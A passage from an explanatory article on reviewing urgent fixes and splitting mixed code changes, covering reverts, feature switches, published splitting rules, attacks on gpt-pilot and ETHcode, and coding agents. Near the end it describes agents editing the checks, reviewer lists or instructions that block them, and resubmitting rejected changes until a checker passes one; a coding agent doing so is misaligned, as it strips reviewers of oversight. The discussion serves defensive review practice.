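| Files changed | 3.9 | 27.7 |
| Lines added | 25.7 | 90 |
| Lines removed | 9.3 | 54.4 |

Urgent fixes were also less likely to change test files, and maintainers merged more of them. They had slightly fewer reviewers, with a median of 2 compared with 2.3 for regular ones.

Thirty-seven is a small sample, and the time limits may explain part of the difference in size, since small changes tend to close quickly. The other two models found more cases, but the researchers disagreed with about half of those they checked by hand. Still, an emergency approval request with hundreds of changed lines looks unusual, and the reviewer should suspect that it contains more than the repair.

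No controlled experiment seems to have tested how a tight deadline affects code review. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers on software work in general. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure got more done but the quality of their work fell. Kamalı and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that hurried reviewers miss more defects.

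Knowledge may reduce the effect of time pressure. Kuutila and colleagues mention a study in which accounting professionals did better under time pressure and students did worse. If the same is true of reviewers, it's worth waiting a few minutes for someone who knows the code.

### How often repairs are faulty

Repairs to released software often go wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied fixes to large operating systems, including Linux, FreeBSD and a commercial product. Of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release, at least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, the rate was 39%.

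Wu, in a technical report from Northwestern University, gives a much lower figure of about 6% for Linux kernel patches. The two figures seem to measure different things, since Wu's covers kernel patches in general, while Yin and colleagues looked at fixes for bugs that had already reached users.

Neither figure covers urgent fixes alone, and *Hot Fixing in the Wild* compares their size and handling, not how often they fail. So nobody seems to know how much hurrying adds to the risk. A team should still expect to have to undo an urgent fix sometimes, so before approving one, it should know how to undo it.

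Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never touched the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. Those developers may have written many of the correct fixes too, so the figure doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the mistakes. But it's another reason to have someone who knows the code write or review the fix.

### What counts as an emergency

Google's *Emergencies*, a page in the company's public guide to code review, describes an emergency change as a small one that does something like the following:

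- lets a major launch continue instead of rolling back
- fixes a bug that significantly affects users
- handles a pressing legal issue
- closes a major security hole

Only in these cases should the reviewer put the speed of the review, and whether the code resolves the emergency, ahead of everything else.

SwitchDin's *Emergencies*, an adapted copy of Google's page, also lists situations that don't qualify as emergencies, such as a manager's soft deadline, a developer who wants to finish before the weekend, and reviewers who are asleep in another time zone. Rolling back a change that only breaks tests or the build doesn't qualify either.

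Researchers use the term "hot fix" more loosely. *HotBugs.jar* (Hanna, Sarro and colleagues, 2025) collected 679 confirmed hot fixes from ten Apache projects but classified only 121 as user-facing. Many of the others fixed problems that held up the developers, such as a broken build. These fixes should be made quickly, but they usually still need a full review.

Whoever leads the response to the outage, rather than the author, should use error rates or customer reports to decide whether a change with "urgent" in its title is urgent.

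Two official sources cover emergency changes to computer systems more broadly: the configuration-management guide from the US standards agency NIST (2021) and *Emergency Modifications*, a page from a US bank regulators' handbook, archived in 2013.

| | Google | NIST | Bank regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A reviewer, as usual | Whoever the organisation's expedited procedure names | Whoever the abbreviated procedure names |
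| What may be shorter or missing | Attention to anything except speed and whether the code works | The established process, if there's no time for it | Request, evaluation and approval; thorough testing, if there are backups and a way to undo the change |
| What must follow | A more thorough review | Analysis, testing and approval after the fact, with review by the organisation's change board | Detailed evaluation and documentation |
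| When | After the emergency | "As soon as is practical" | "As soon as possible" |

NIST is the most permissive, allowing approval after a change is made. That may be necessary when an administrator has to replace a failed server at night, but it's harder to justify for code, because another developer can read a short repair in a couple of minutes. A sensible minimum is for someone other than the author to read every line before it goes live, and for somebody to record who approved it and any steps they skipped. The reviewer can leave comments on style and structure for later.

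None of the three documents sets a fixed deadline for the later review. Without a deadline, a busy team can easily put the review off until everyone has forgotten the outage. The end of the next working day seems reasonable, though no study appears to have compared deadlines.

### Reverting first

An urgent problem often follows a change that can be undone. Google Cloud attributes most problems in running systems to a change, such as a new configuration, a new version of the program, or a change to a service the program depends on.

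Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's teams roll back a bad release first and investigate afterwards. He has seen hurried fixes fail to solve the problem or make it worse "any number of times", though he gives no count. Even a fix that works can expose other faults, because it takes the system further from the last version known to be good.

Some open-source projects have the same policy. Chromium's developers call ChromiumOS a "revert-first project" and consider it generally very safe to revert a recent change known to have caused a failure. For Apache Beam, a data-processing project, *Post-commit policies details* sets out three steps: revert the change, rerun the tests, and only then publish the revert.

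Some releases are hard to undo. Hilton gives the example of a release that changes a database's structure, since the previous version of the program wasn't written to handle the new structure. He recommends first releasing a version that can handle it but has no new features. If the next release goes wrong, the team can go back to that version without changing the database.

Reverting a mixed change undoes all of it, which may include a security fix. The reviewer should therefore read the original change as well as the revert.

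### Checking that a revert is exact

Since a revert should be the exact inverse of an earlier change, the reviewer can make one mechanically and compare:

```
git switch --detach <base>       # the code before the revert
git revert --no-commit <bad>     # undo the commit that the revert names
git diff --cached -R <branch>    # what else the submission changes
```

If the last command prints nothing, the submission is an exact revert. Any output is new code that needs its own explanation. Git may also report a conflict if later work changed the same lines. Someone then has to resolve the conflict by hand, and the reviewer should read those lines as closely as any other edit. More simply, the reviewer can ignore the submitted revert and use the one Git just made.

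This comparison would have exposed an attack on gpt-pilot, an AI tool for writing software. *Pythagora-io/gpt-pilot Compromised on GitHub* (Kurmi, 2026), an analysis published by the security company StepSecurity, reports that on 8 June 2026 an attacker who had taken over a co-founder's account added a commit titled "Revert 'Implemented weekend discount'". The commit did undo the discount, but it also added two files and changed a third so that running gpt-pilot would start a program that stole passwords and keys.

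Kurmi found a clean version of the commit with the same message, author name and date. It changed only the two files involved in the discount. The other version also changed three files unrelated to it. The matching details were not evidence that the other version was safe, because Git lets whoever makes a commit choose its author name and date.

No reviewer had the chance to make that comparison, because the project had not protected its main branch and the attacker could replace the branch's history without opening a pull request. An exact-revert check is useful only if the project forces changes to go through it. NIST says of procedures in general that without access restrictions, nothing stops people from going around them.

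An automatic style checker rejected the attacker's code twice, about 12 minutes apart, but it ran after the code was already on the main branch and flagged only the code's layout. Kurmi gives the checker too much credit when he says it blocked the attack. He himself warns that anyone who downloaded the project from the time the code reached the main branch until the owners restored it may have received the malicious files. If the project had required a pull request, an approval and passing checks, the code would at least have had to wait for a reviewer.

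### Switching a feature off

If a revert isn't practical, the team may be able to switch off the failing feature. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* argues that teams should measure how quickly they reduce the harm to users, not how quickly they find and fix the cause. It also warns that an emergency switch takes a lot of work to prepare.

On 5 December 2025, a switch failed at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. According to the company's post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), engineers were protecting customers against a serious security flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The protection required servers to hold more of each incoming request in memory, and the engineers were introducing that change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Because customers didn't depend on the tool, the engineers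 made a second change to turn it off.

The second change went through a different system, which updates every server within seconds. The switch had worked before, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. On the company's older servers, it triggered a programming error that had gone undetected for years, affecting about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Engineers declared an incident three minutes after the change and reversed the change 21 minutes later. The reversal reached every server about a minute after that.

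The two changes were already separate, so a rule that only required splitting them would have made no difference. The less important one went through the faster process. Reading it closely probably wouldn't have helped much, since the error was in old code it didn't touch. Trying it on a few servers first would have exposed the problem before it affected most customers.

A reviewer could also have asked whether the protection required turning the tool off. Cloudflare doesn't say whether the rollout could have continued with the tool running. If so, the second change was routine maintenance and didn't need an instant release. Otherwise, it was a necessary part of the protection and should have been released as gradually as the first change.

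An outage on 18 November had also begun when a change meant to improve customers' security spread across the whole network. Cloudflare had planned safeguards after that outage but hadn't finished them. According to the post-mortem, they include releasing both configuration changes and threat-response data gradually. Cloudflare's follow-up plan of 19 December, "Code Orange: Fail Small", gave this work priority over everything else.

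### Twelve lines of repair and 300 of clean-up

Suppose the online shop starts selling gift cards at noon, and within ten minutes nobody can pay without one. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this and submits the result under the title "URGENT: fix checkout". It changes 312 lines. According to the description, the agent also tidied up the checkout code.

The shop's error log confirms that customers can't pay, so this is an emergency. The reviewer first asks about a revert. But the release altered the database, and the old program can't read the orders of customers who have already bought gift cards. The developers didn't build a switch for the feature either. They need a repair, and these are the 12 lines that provide it:

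```diff
 checkout.py
 def amount_to_charge(order):
+    if order.gift_card is None:
+        return order.total
     return order.total - order.gift_card.balance

 receipt.py
 def receipt_lines(order):
     lines = [order.total]
-    lines.append(order.gift_card.balance)
+    if order.gift_card is not None:
+        lines.append(order.gift_card.balance)
     return lines

 test_checkout.py
+def test_charge_without_gift_card():
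+    order = Order(total=40, gift_card=None)
+    assert amount_to_charge(order) == 40
+
+def test_receipt_without_gift_card():
+    order = Order(total=40, gift_card=None)
+    assert receipt_lines(order) == [40]
```

The author can copy them to a new branch:

```
git switch -c repair <live>      # start from the version now running
git checkout -p <branch>         # choose only the edits the repair needs
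git diff --cached --shortstat    # 3 files, 11 lines added, 1 removed
```

If the clean-up renamed something on the same lines, it may be quicker to type the repair again.

For each line, the reviewer asks whether customers would still be unable to pay without it. The two new lines in `checkout.py` are needed. So are the edits in `receipt.py`, because the shop prepares the receipt before it completes the order. The tests aren't needed for customers to pay, but they don't run in the live shop, and they are the quickest way to show that the repair works. They should fail on the version now running and pass on the new one.

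A colleague who knows the checkout code reads the 12 lines and approves them. The team updates one server, sees the errors stop there, and updates the others.

The other 300 lines go into an ordinary pull request based on the repaired version. The checks for refactorings leave one line unexplained. The agent had deleted a call that marks a gift card as spent, perhaps because nothing used its result. If the original pull request had gone live, customers could have kept reusing the same card, and everyone would have considered the emergency over because the checkout worked.

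By the end of the next working day, someone who wasn't involved in the emergency reviews the repair again. They first confirm that the live code matches what the colleague approved. They then search the project for other places that assume every order has a gift card, and find one in the refund page. They also notice that a card worth more than the order produces a negative charge. That mistake was in the original feature, and the emergency reviewer was right not to spend time on it.

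The later review is also the time to decide whether to keep the fix. Hanna, Sarro and colleagues point out that a partial fix that only relieves the symptoms can be useful while developers work on a lasting one. Somebody has to make sure that the lasting fix follows and that the team removes any temporary access or settings it used during the outage.

### Whether there is time to split

Splitting out the urgent repair can save time, even though it means rearranging code while customers can't pay. Reviewers in the JPacman experiment took about 14 minutes to read roughly 100 lines. At that speed, the shop's 312 lines would take about 44 minutes and the 12-line repair less than two. If splitting takes five minutes and the reviewer would otherwise read every line, it saves more than half an hour.

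In practice, a reviewer in a hurry would probably skim the clean-up or ignore it, and then splitting really does prolong the outage by five minutes. Counting only downtime, that's worthwhile if

p × D > 5,

where p is the probability that the extra lines cause another outage and D is how many minutes that outage would last. For a second outage of 25 minutes, like Cloudflare's, p would have to exceed 20%. For one of two hours, it would have to exceed about 4%. Tidying up is often less risky than that, so the objection has some force.

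But a bad edit can do harm without causing downtime. The deleted gift-card line wouldn't have caused an outage, and the shop might have lost money for weeks before anyone noticed. A planted edit could do much more damage. For most systems, a five-minute delay is minor compared with losses like these, though perhaps not for a system that lives depend on.

The team can usually avoid the choice by ending the outage first with a revert or a tested switch. The author can then divide the change without pressure. Asking the developer or agent for the smallest possible repair at the start also helps, because then there's nothing to separate.

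Occasionally the repair depends on the clean-up, for instance because it uses a function that the clean-up created, and rewriting it would take too long. The person leading the response may then have to accept the whole change. If so, the later review has to cover all 312 lines, and the team should finish it the same day if it can, because the unread lines are already running.

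## Writing and enforcing a rule on splitting

Outside an emergency, a programmer who writes a mixed change usually has time to split it, but often nobody asks them to. With a written rule, the reviewer doesn't have to justify the request every time. The Linux kernel's developers, Google, and the OpenStack project, which makes software for running cloud data centres, have each published such a rule.

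### Three published rules

The Linux kernel's rule on splitting is in *Submitting patches*, part of its documentation. Google's *Small CLs* covers changelists, its term for changes, and OpenStack's *Git Commit Good Practice* covers commits.

| | Linux | Google | OpenStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One "logical change", justifiable by itself | One self-contained change | One "logical change" |
| Keep apart | Bug fixes and performance work; a new interface and the driver that uses it; moving code and editing it | Refactorings and features or fixes; preferably also code and its configuration | Spacing and functional edits; unrelated functional edits; refactorings and features; a public interface and its implementation |
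| Size | About 15 patches at a time | 100 lines is usually fine, 1,000 usually too many | No figure: split whatever can be split |
| Exceptions | A single change to many files stays together | Small clean-ups; large changes if the reviewers agree in advance | None stated |

None of the three defines "logical" or "self-contained" precisely. As a rough test, Linux and OpenStack developers assume that a change probably needs splitting if its description gets long. This test is less useful for coding agents, which tend to write long descriptions anyway, so counting a change's purposes is safer.

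The rules differ most on small clean-ups. Google lets an author correct a local variable's name as part of a bug fix. OpenStack asks authors to put even spacing edits in a separate commit, because they obscure functional changes. Linux forbids modifying moved code in the same patch that moves it. Under that rule, the shop's pricing functions would have moved unchanged in one patch, and the change from `and` to `or` would have needed a separate patch.

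The rule also needs to match the unit that reviewers approve. OpenStack uses Gerrit, where each commit gets its own review, so a rule about commits works there. On GitHub, one approval covers a whole pull request, however neatly the author has divided the commits, so a team there should apply its rule to pull requests.

OpenStack's guidance includes a case where mixing changes did some harm. On 1 June 2012, a developer restructured the code that starts and stops virtual machines. The same commit began using a function that exists only in newer versions of libvirt, the library that controls those machines. Reviewers missed the new requirement among the restructured code. Developers traced the resulting problem to this commit fairly quickly, but they couldn't simply revert it because it contained so much else. A developer proposed the guidance later that month on the OpenStack mailing list,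 in *Thoughts on improving OpenStack GIT commit practice/history* (2012). Since the bad examples came before the rule, they are the reason for it and don't show that people ignored it.

### A rule in six clauses

A team could combine the three rules, and add what the cases in the earlier sections suggest, as follows:

1. Each change has one purpose, which its description states in a sentence. New tests for that purpose belong to the same change.
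2. A refactoring doesn't share a change with edits that alter behaviour, except for a small clean-up inside a function that the change has to edit anyway.
3. A dependency update contains only the packages, the lockfile and the code that has to change with them. Its description names each new package and the code that will use it.
4. Edits to permissions, build scripts, existing tests and the review process each go in a separate change.
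5. If a change has more than 400 changed lines or 20 files, the author splits it further or asks for an exception.
6. Only a person other than the author can grant an exception, and they record the reason before the change merges.

The first clause guards against leftovers like the shop's higher refund limit. People will still disagree about what belongs in a fix, so a doubtful line counts as a leftover until its author explains it.

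Separating refactorings lets the reviewer use checks that only work if behaviour should stay the same. According to Chromium's developers, it also helps authors, because the team can revert new behaviour that causes a fault without undoing the refactoring. The exception for small clean-ups follows Google's. A risky edit could still be hidden in a small clean-up, but the reviewer has to read the whole function anyway.

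The dependency clause guards against what happened to ETHcode, where an overhaul included a new package. It would also have applied to OpenStack's libvirt commit if the author had realised that the new function raised the minimum version. A dependency can change without any edit to the file that lists dependencies, and then only someone who knows the library will notice.

The edits in the fourth clause are often short, but they affect who can do what, or which mistakes later checks can catch. An edited build script can put code into the finished program that isn't in the source files, as happened in the attack on xz Utils. An edit to the review process can remove the requirement for a second approval. When such an edit is in a separate change, somebody who knows the subject can review it without having to read anything else.

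Google wants new tests in the same change as the code they cover, and the first clause follows that. Edits to existing tests are riskier, because an author who breaks something can also delete the test that would have caught it. But if the shop raises its refund limit, the old test for the limit will fail unless it changes at the same time. An edit like that can stay with the code if the description mentions it and the reviewer reads it first. Other edits to existing tests, especially deletions, should go in a separate change.

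No study supports 400 lines or 20 files in particular. Both are compromises within the range that Google's developers consider debatable. Google also considers the number of files, and might accept a 200-line change in one file but usually not one spread across 50. In data from Rahman and colleagues, changes to two or three files had more later bugs than changes to about ten, so there is no reason to push authors towards the smallest possible change.

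Some large changes serve one purpose and are easy to check. *Small CLs* allows large changes that delete files or come from a trusted refactoring tool. Public Object's *Code Changes Should Be Small or Mechanical* (2023) makes a similar distinction in its title. According to Google's *Large-Scale Changes*, the company's largest changes almost always come from automated tools and can affect too many files to submit at once. A reviewer can readily grant these exceptions after repeating the edit and getting the same result.

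Other work is hard to split because the program would be unsafe with only half of it. A handout from Google's testing team suggests putting such a feature behind a switch that stays off until all the parts are in. It adds that a change can still focus on one thing even if it can't be small.

The last clause prevents authors from exempting themselves. Google asks authors to get their reviewers' consent before writing a large change, which also avoids arguments about finished work. The clause specifies a person because much of today's review involves no people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in the same repositories. Of the agent-written ones with a recorded review, 58% were reviewed only by other agents and 8% only by people. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, but a team shouldn't assume so. Emergency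 exceptions also need a deadline for the later review.

### What a machine can check

| Clause | Automatic check | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One purpose | The description isn't empty | Whether every edit serves the purpose |
| Refactoring apart | Repeating a mechanical edit; comparing test results | Whether any remaining difference matters |
| Dependencies alone | Which packages are new | Whether the project needs them, and whether the other code has to change with them |
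| Permissions, build scripts, tests, review process | Which files changed | Whether an ordinary file also controls access |
| Size | Lines and files | Whether the parts make sense by themselves |
| Exceptions | Who granted one, and when | Whether the reason is good |

The fourth clause is the easiest to automate. This check fails if a change edits guarded files together with others:

```
files=$(git diff --name-only --no-renames <base>...<branch>)
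guarded='^(\.github/|build/|permissions/)'
if echo "$files" | grep -qE "$guarded" &&
   echo "$files" | grep -qvE "$guarded"
then exit 1
fi
```

Without `--no-renames`, Git would list a file moved out of a guarded folder only under its new name, and the check could miss it. The check currently treats all guarded files as one group, so it needs a separate pattern for each group to keep permissions apart from build scripts. It also can't detect permissions written into ordinary files. For example, the shop's refund limit, which is a kind of permission, is in `refunds.py`.

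There is no comparable check that a commit has a single purpose. Lin and colleagues left purpose out of their definition of a valid split because reasonable developers draw the boundaries differently, so their definition allows everything to stay in one commit. A language model can point out edits that seem unrelated, but even the best agent's groupings agreed only moderately with the developers' own. Its output should therefore prompt a question to the author rather than a rejection.

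The checks have to run on the version that will merge. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45% of the merged pull requests made with Claude Code had changed between submission and merging, so a check run only at submission would have missed those edits. The Linux developers have a similar rule for approvals: if a patch changes substantially after a reviewer has approved it, the author should remove that reviewer's "Reviewed-by" line.

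Linux also has a weaker kind of approval, "Acked-by". When a patch affects several parts of the kernel, a maintainer's "Acked-by" usually covers only the part they maintain. A mixed patch can therefore have an "Acked-by" from several people even though none of them approved all of it. Other teams can have the same problem without noticing, because an ordinary approval doesn't record what the reviewer read.

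*Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) recommends running automatic checks for formatting and missing documentation before a person looks at the change, so that reviewers can spend their time on correctness and design.

### The rule applied to ETHcode

ETHcode's pull request exceeded the size limit tenfold. Besides the overhaul described earlier, the contributor claimed to have added new features, according to ReversingLabs. There is no published count of the lines for each purpose, but the rule would have produced roughly these parts:

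| Part | Main check |
|---|---|
| Add the testing framework, with tests for existing functions | Do the tests pass on the old code? |
| Remove old configuration | Does anything still read it? |
| Update existing packages | What changed in the published code? |
| Add viem | Is this the real package, and what else does it bring? |
| Move existing functions to viem | Do the new tests still pass? |
| Remove packages that nothing uses any more | Does the old name still appear anywhere? |
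| Add new features, one part for each | Does the feature do only what its description states? |
| Left over: `keythereum-utils` and the line that loads it | Which of the parts above needs this? |

The testing framework comes first so that its tests can protect the later parts. Moving the existing functions to viem is probably the largest part, and it might need dividing further under the size clause, perhaps by feature. Cutting the 4,000 lines into ten pieces of 400 would also have satisfied the size clause, but the two bad lines would have stayed hidden among legitimate ones.

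ETHcode already used a package called `keythereum`, and ReversingLabs think the attackers chose the name `keythereum-utils` to make their package look like a helper library for it. A reviewer would easily accept it in a long list of new packages. If the change is split and the package doesn't belong to any of the parts, its author has to explain what it is for.

The contributor could have submitted the two lines separately as "Add helper functions for keythereum". The reviewer would then have had two lines to approve instead of 4,000, and a description that had to name the code using the package. Opening the package would have been the obvious next step, but a splitting rule only makes that more likely. A reviewer who approved the two lines without opening the package would still have let the attack through.

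### Authors who mislabel a part

Labels can make review less careful. In *Structure & Behavior PRs*, Beck proposes that every pull request contain only structural changes or only behaviour changes, with a label so that reviewers know what to expect. He predicts that reviewers will approve the structural ones quickly. If so, an author who wants a quick approval has a reason to choose the structural label. Honest authors also misclassify changes, as the Scrapy developer did with the retry limit.

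A change's label is best used to choose which checks to run, rather than how much attention to pay. A change labelled as a refactoring gets the refactoring checks, and if they find a difference in behaviour, the label was wrong. A machine can confirm that a "documentation" change edits only documentation. This approach works poorly for a large restructuring done by hand, because no tool can reproduce it and generated tests miss many differences. The reviewer then has to read it as closely as a new feature, so the label saves no time.

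### The cost of more approvals

Every review has a fixed overhead, because the reviewer has to stop other work and learn what the change is about. *DeputyDev* (2025), a study of an AI review assistant, notes that this overhead takes up the largest share of review time for small changes, and gives the example of a 10-line change that takes ten minutes to review. At the speed of the JPacman reviewers, reading 10 lines would take 1.4 minutes, so the other 8.6 minutes would be overhead.

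The example is an illustration, not a measurement, but it allows a rough comparison. Reading ETHcode's 4,000 lines at that speed would take 560 minutes, or more than nine hours. Reviewing them in ten parts adds nine more starts:

9 × 8.6 ≈ 77 minutes,

or about 14% more reading time. For a 12-line change, the review takes about 10 minutes whole and 19 minutes in two parts, so splitting nearly doubles the cost. That is a good argument for the small clean-up exception and a weak one against splitting large changes.

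The overhead is lower if one person reviews several parts in one sitting. Stacked pull requests help because, as GitHub explains, the team can merge a whole stack with one click. InfoQ (2026) quotes an estimate that the practical limit for a stack is three or four pull requests, because beyond that, tracking the dependencies takes more effort than stacking saves. ETHcode's ten parts would therefore need about three stacks.

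Waiting is harder to avoid. If each batch waits a day for a reviewer, three batches take three days, and the author may have to redo later parts when an earlier one changes. Volunteers may also give up. Maintainers of a dormant project who are offered a free overhaul can't easily demand that the contributor resubmit it in ten parts. They have no good solution, but they can split the change themselves, decline it, or accept the risk. If they accept the risk, they should at least check the new packages.

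### Parts too small to understand

A small part, such as a refactoring that prepares for a feature, can be hard to judge by itself. So each description should explain how its part fits into the whole, and the reviewer should be able to see the later parts before deciding about the first. The Linux developers require a self-contained description even for a resubmitted patch, because some reviewers won't have seen the earlier version.

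That reply is good enough for most features, but it fails if the later parts don't exist yet. The author may not know what the later code will look like, so a reviewer who approves the preparation is partly trusting a plan. Merging the preparation together with its first real use avoids this but means a longer wait.

Google's guidance says that reviewers rarely complain that a change is too small. The lack of complaints doesn't show that small changes give reviewers enough context, because people don't usually complain about context they don't know is missing.

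### Harm spread over several changes

Splitting can also separate edits that are harmful only in combination. A developer who reads the dependency clause strictly could put ETHcode's two bad lines in different parts, where each would look less suspicious. The clause requires the description to name the code that will use a new package, so that the reviewer looks at both the package and the code.

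It can also happen by accident, with different authors. Suppose one of the shop's developers makes the first of these edits and a colleague makes the second a fortnight later:

```diff
 refunds.py
-def refund(order, amount):
-    if amount > 100:
+def refund(order, amount, approved=False):
+    if amount > 100 and not approved:
         require_manager_approval()

 refund_page.py
-    refund(order, amount=form["amount"])
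+    refund(order, **form)
```

The first edit lets a manager approve a batch of refunds in advance by adding an `approved` parameter, which defaults to false so that existing calls behave as before. The second edit passes every field of the web form to the function, so that developers don't have to list new fields one by one. Before the first edit, an unexpected field would only have caused an error. With both edits in place, anyone who adds a field called `approved` to the form can get a refund of any size without a manager's approval.

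Each change serves one purpose, has an accurate description and is only a few lines long, so the six clauses don't help. If both edits belong to the same piece of work, a seventh clause can:

7. When several changes belong to one piece of work, someone reviews their combined diff before the last one merges.

`git diff <start> <end>` shows the combined diff. The reviewer has already read the parts, so they can concentrate on what users, or the program itself, can now do that they couldn't before. For a long series, this second reading may take an hour or more, and it brings back some of the difficulty that splitting was meant to remove. Limiting it to files that deal with money, permissions or outside input makes it manageable.

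Unrelated changes are a bigger problem, because nobody knows which ones to combine. A team that merges 200 changes a month has

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

possible pairs, before counting groups of three. Instead of comparing changes, the team can periodically review what the sensitive code now allows:

```
git diff <last-review> HEAD -- refunds.py refund_page.py
```

A team can also design the program so that a harmful combination of edits has no effect. In the shop, the step that pays out refunds could look up the manager's recorded approval itself instead of relying on another part of the program to confirm it. A test that attempts a large refund without that record would catch later edits that remove the check.

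These replies work for dangers someone has thought of. No splitting rule will reliably expose a combination if its pieces are in different projects, or if the author is a patient maintainer who also decides which files count as sensitive.

### Rules for coding agents

An agent will divide its work if asked, so the team can request small parts from the start. Joe Buza, a developer mentioned by InfoQ, tells agents to keep each pull request under 200 lines and limit it to one logical change that makes sense by itself. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* recommends teaching agents to submit an ordered stack of pull requests, and GitHub provides ready-made instructions for its own agent.

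Instructions to split changes are easy to write, but an agent may not follow them. Even when it does, the agent decides where to divide the work and writes all the descriptions, so the team still needs checks that don't depend on it.

Automatic rejection is fairer to an agent than to a volunteer, since an agent can redo the work in minutes. But the check has to define mixing carefully. Watanabe and colleagues sorted pull requests made with Claude Code by purpose and found that 9.0% combined a feature with tests and 7.7% combined a fix with tests. If none of those had a third purpose, about two fifths of the requests with several purposes were acceptable under the rule's first clause. A check that rejected every request with more than one purpose label would have rejected those too.

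Agents can also keep trying. Suppose a language model checks for mixed changes and wrongly passes one in ten. If an agent submits ten versions of the same mixed change and the model's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

This can happen without the agent intending it, because the agent is following its instructions when it resubmits a rejected change. A person should look at the change after the second or third rejection and should be able to see the rejected versions.

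A team can also have a separate system split the change, so that the author doesn't decide which edits appear together. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with RucTangle, one model split patches that another had written. Splitting a patch took less than five minutes on average. RucTangle reproduced the original code every time, but two other splitting tools that use language models each failed to do so on five of the 131 patches, so the team still has to check automatically that the final code matches the original.

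Using a second model doesn't guarantee an independent view, because it reads the first model's comments and may have similar weaknesses. One option is to compare the two models' splits and ask about any edit they group differently, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The rule also has to be out of the agent's reach. Many projects keep their checks, their lists of required reviewers and their instructions to agents in the same repository as the code, where an agent can edit them. It may do so for an innocent reason, such as a failing check that stands between it and a finished task. The project can prevent this as follows:

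- The check runs from the version on the main branch, not the version in the submitted change.
- The agent's account can't change the project's settings, approve changes or grant exceptions.
- A person approves every edit to the checks, the list of reviewers and the agent's instructions.
- Every change carries the name of the task it came from, so that a reviewer can combine all the changes from one task, even if several agents wrote them.

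The last measure makes the combined review easier for agents than for people, who often don't record their reasons for a change. It doesn't connect separate tasks, so the refund problem could still arise if two agents made the two edits for different developers.

### Measured effects

No published study seems to have measured how defects or hidden edits change after a project adopts a splitting rule. OpenStack bases its guidance on examples, Google bases its guidance on experience, and Beck invites readers to try his rule for a week. Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that restricted or disabled pull requests with similar projects that didn't. However, they will look at contributions and review activity, and a ban on pull requests is a much harsher policy than a splitting rule.

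Research on the speed of review is also inconclusive. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reviews earlier studies that disagree. One study of GitHub projects found that reviewers get to shorter pull requests sooner. Another, of the Linux kernel, linked a patch's size to how long its review took but not to how long it took to be merged into the kernel. A third, of 97,463 pull requests, did not establish that more changed lines meant a longer wait. Even a clear result on speed wouldn't show how carefully changes were reviewed, since a reviewer can be fast because the change is simple or because they barely read it.

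A company with many teams could test the rule by introducing it for a random half of them first and for the rest six months later. It could then compare how often each half reverts changes, how many unexplained edits reviewers find, and how long work takes from the first submission to the last merge. The count of unexplained edits needs the most care because the rule tells reviewers to look for them. To correct for that, someone who doesn't know which teams had the rule could go through a sample of merged changes from both halves and count the unexplained edits that reviewers missed.
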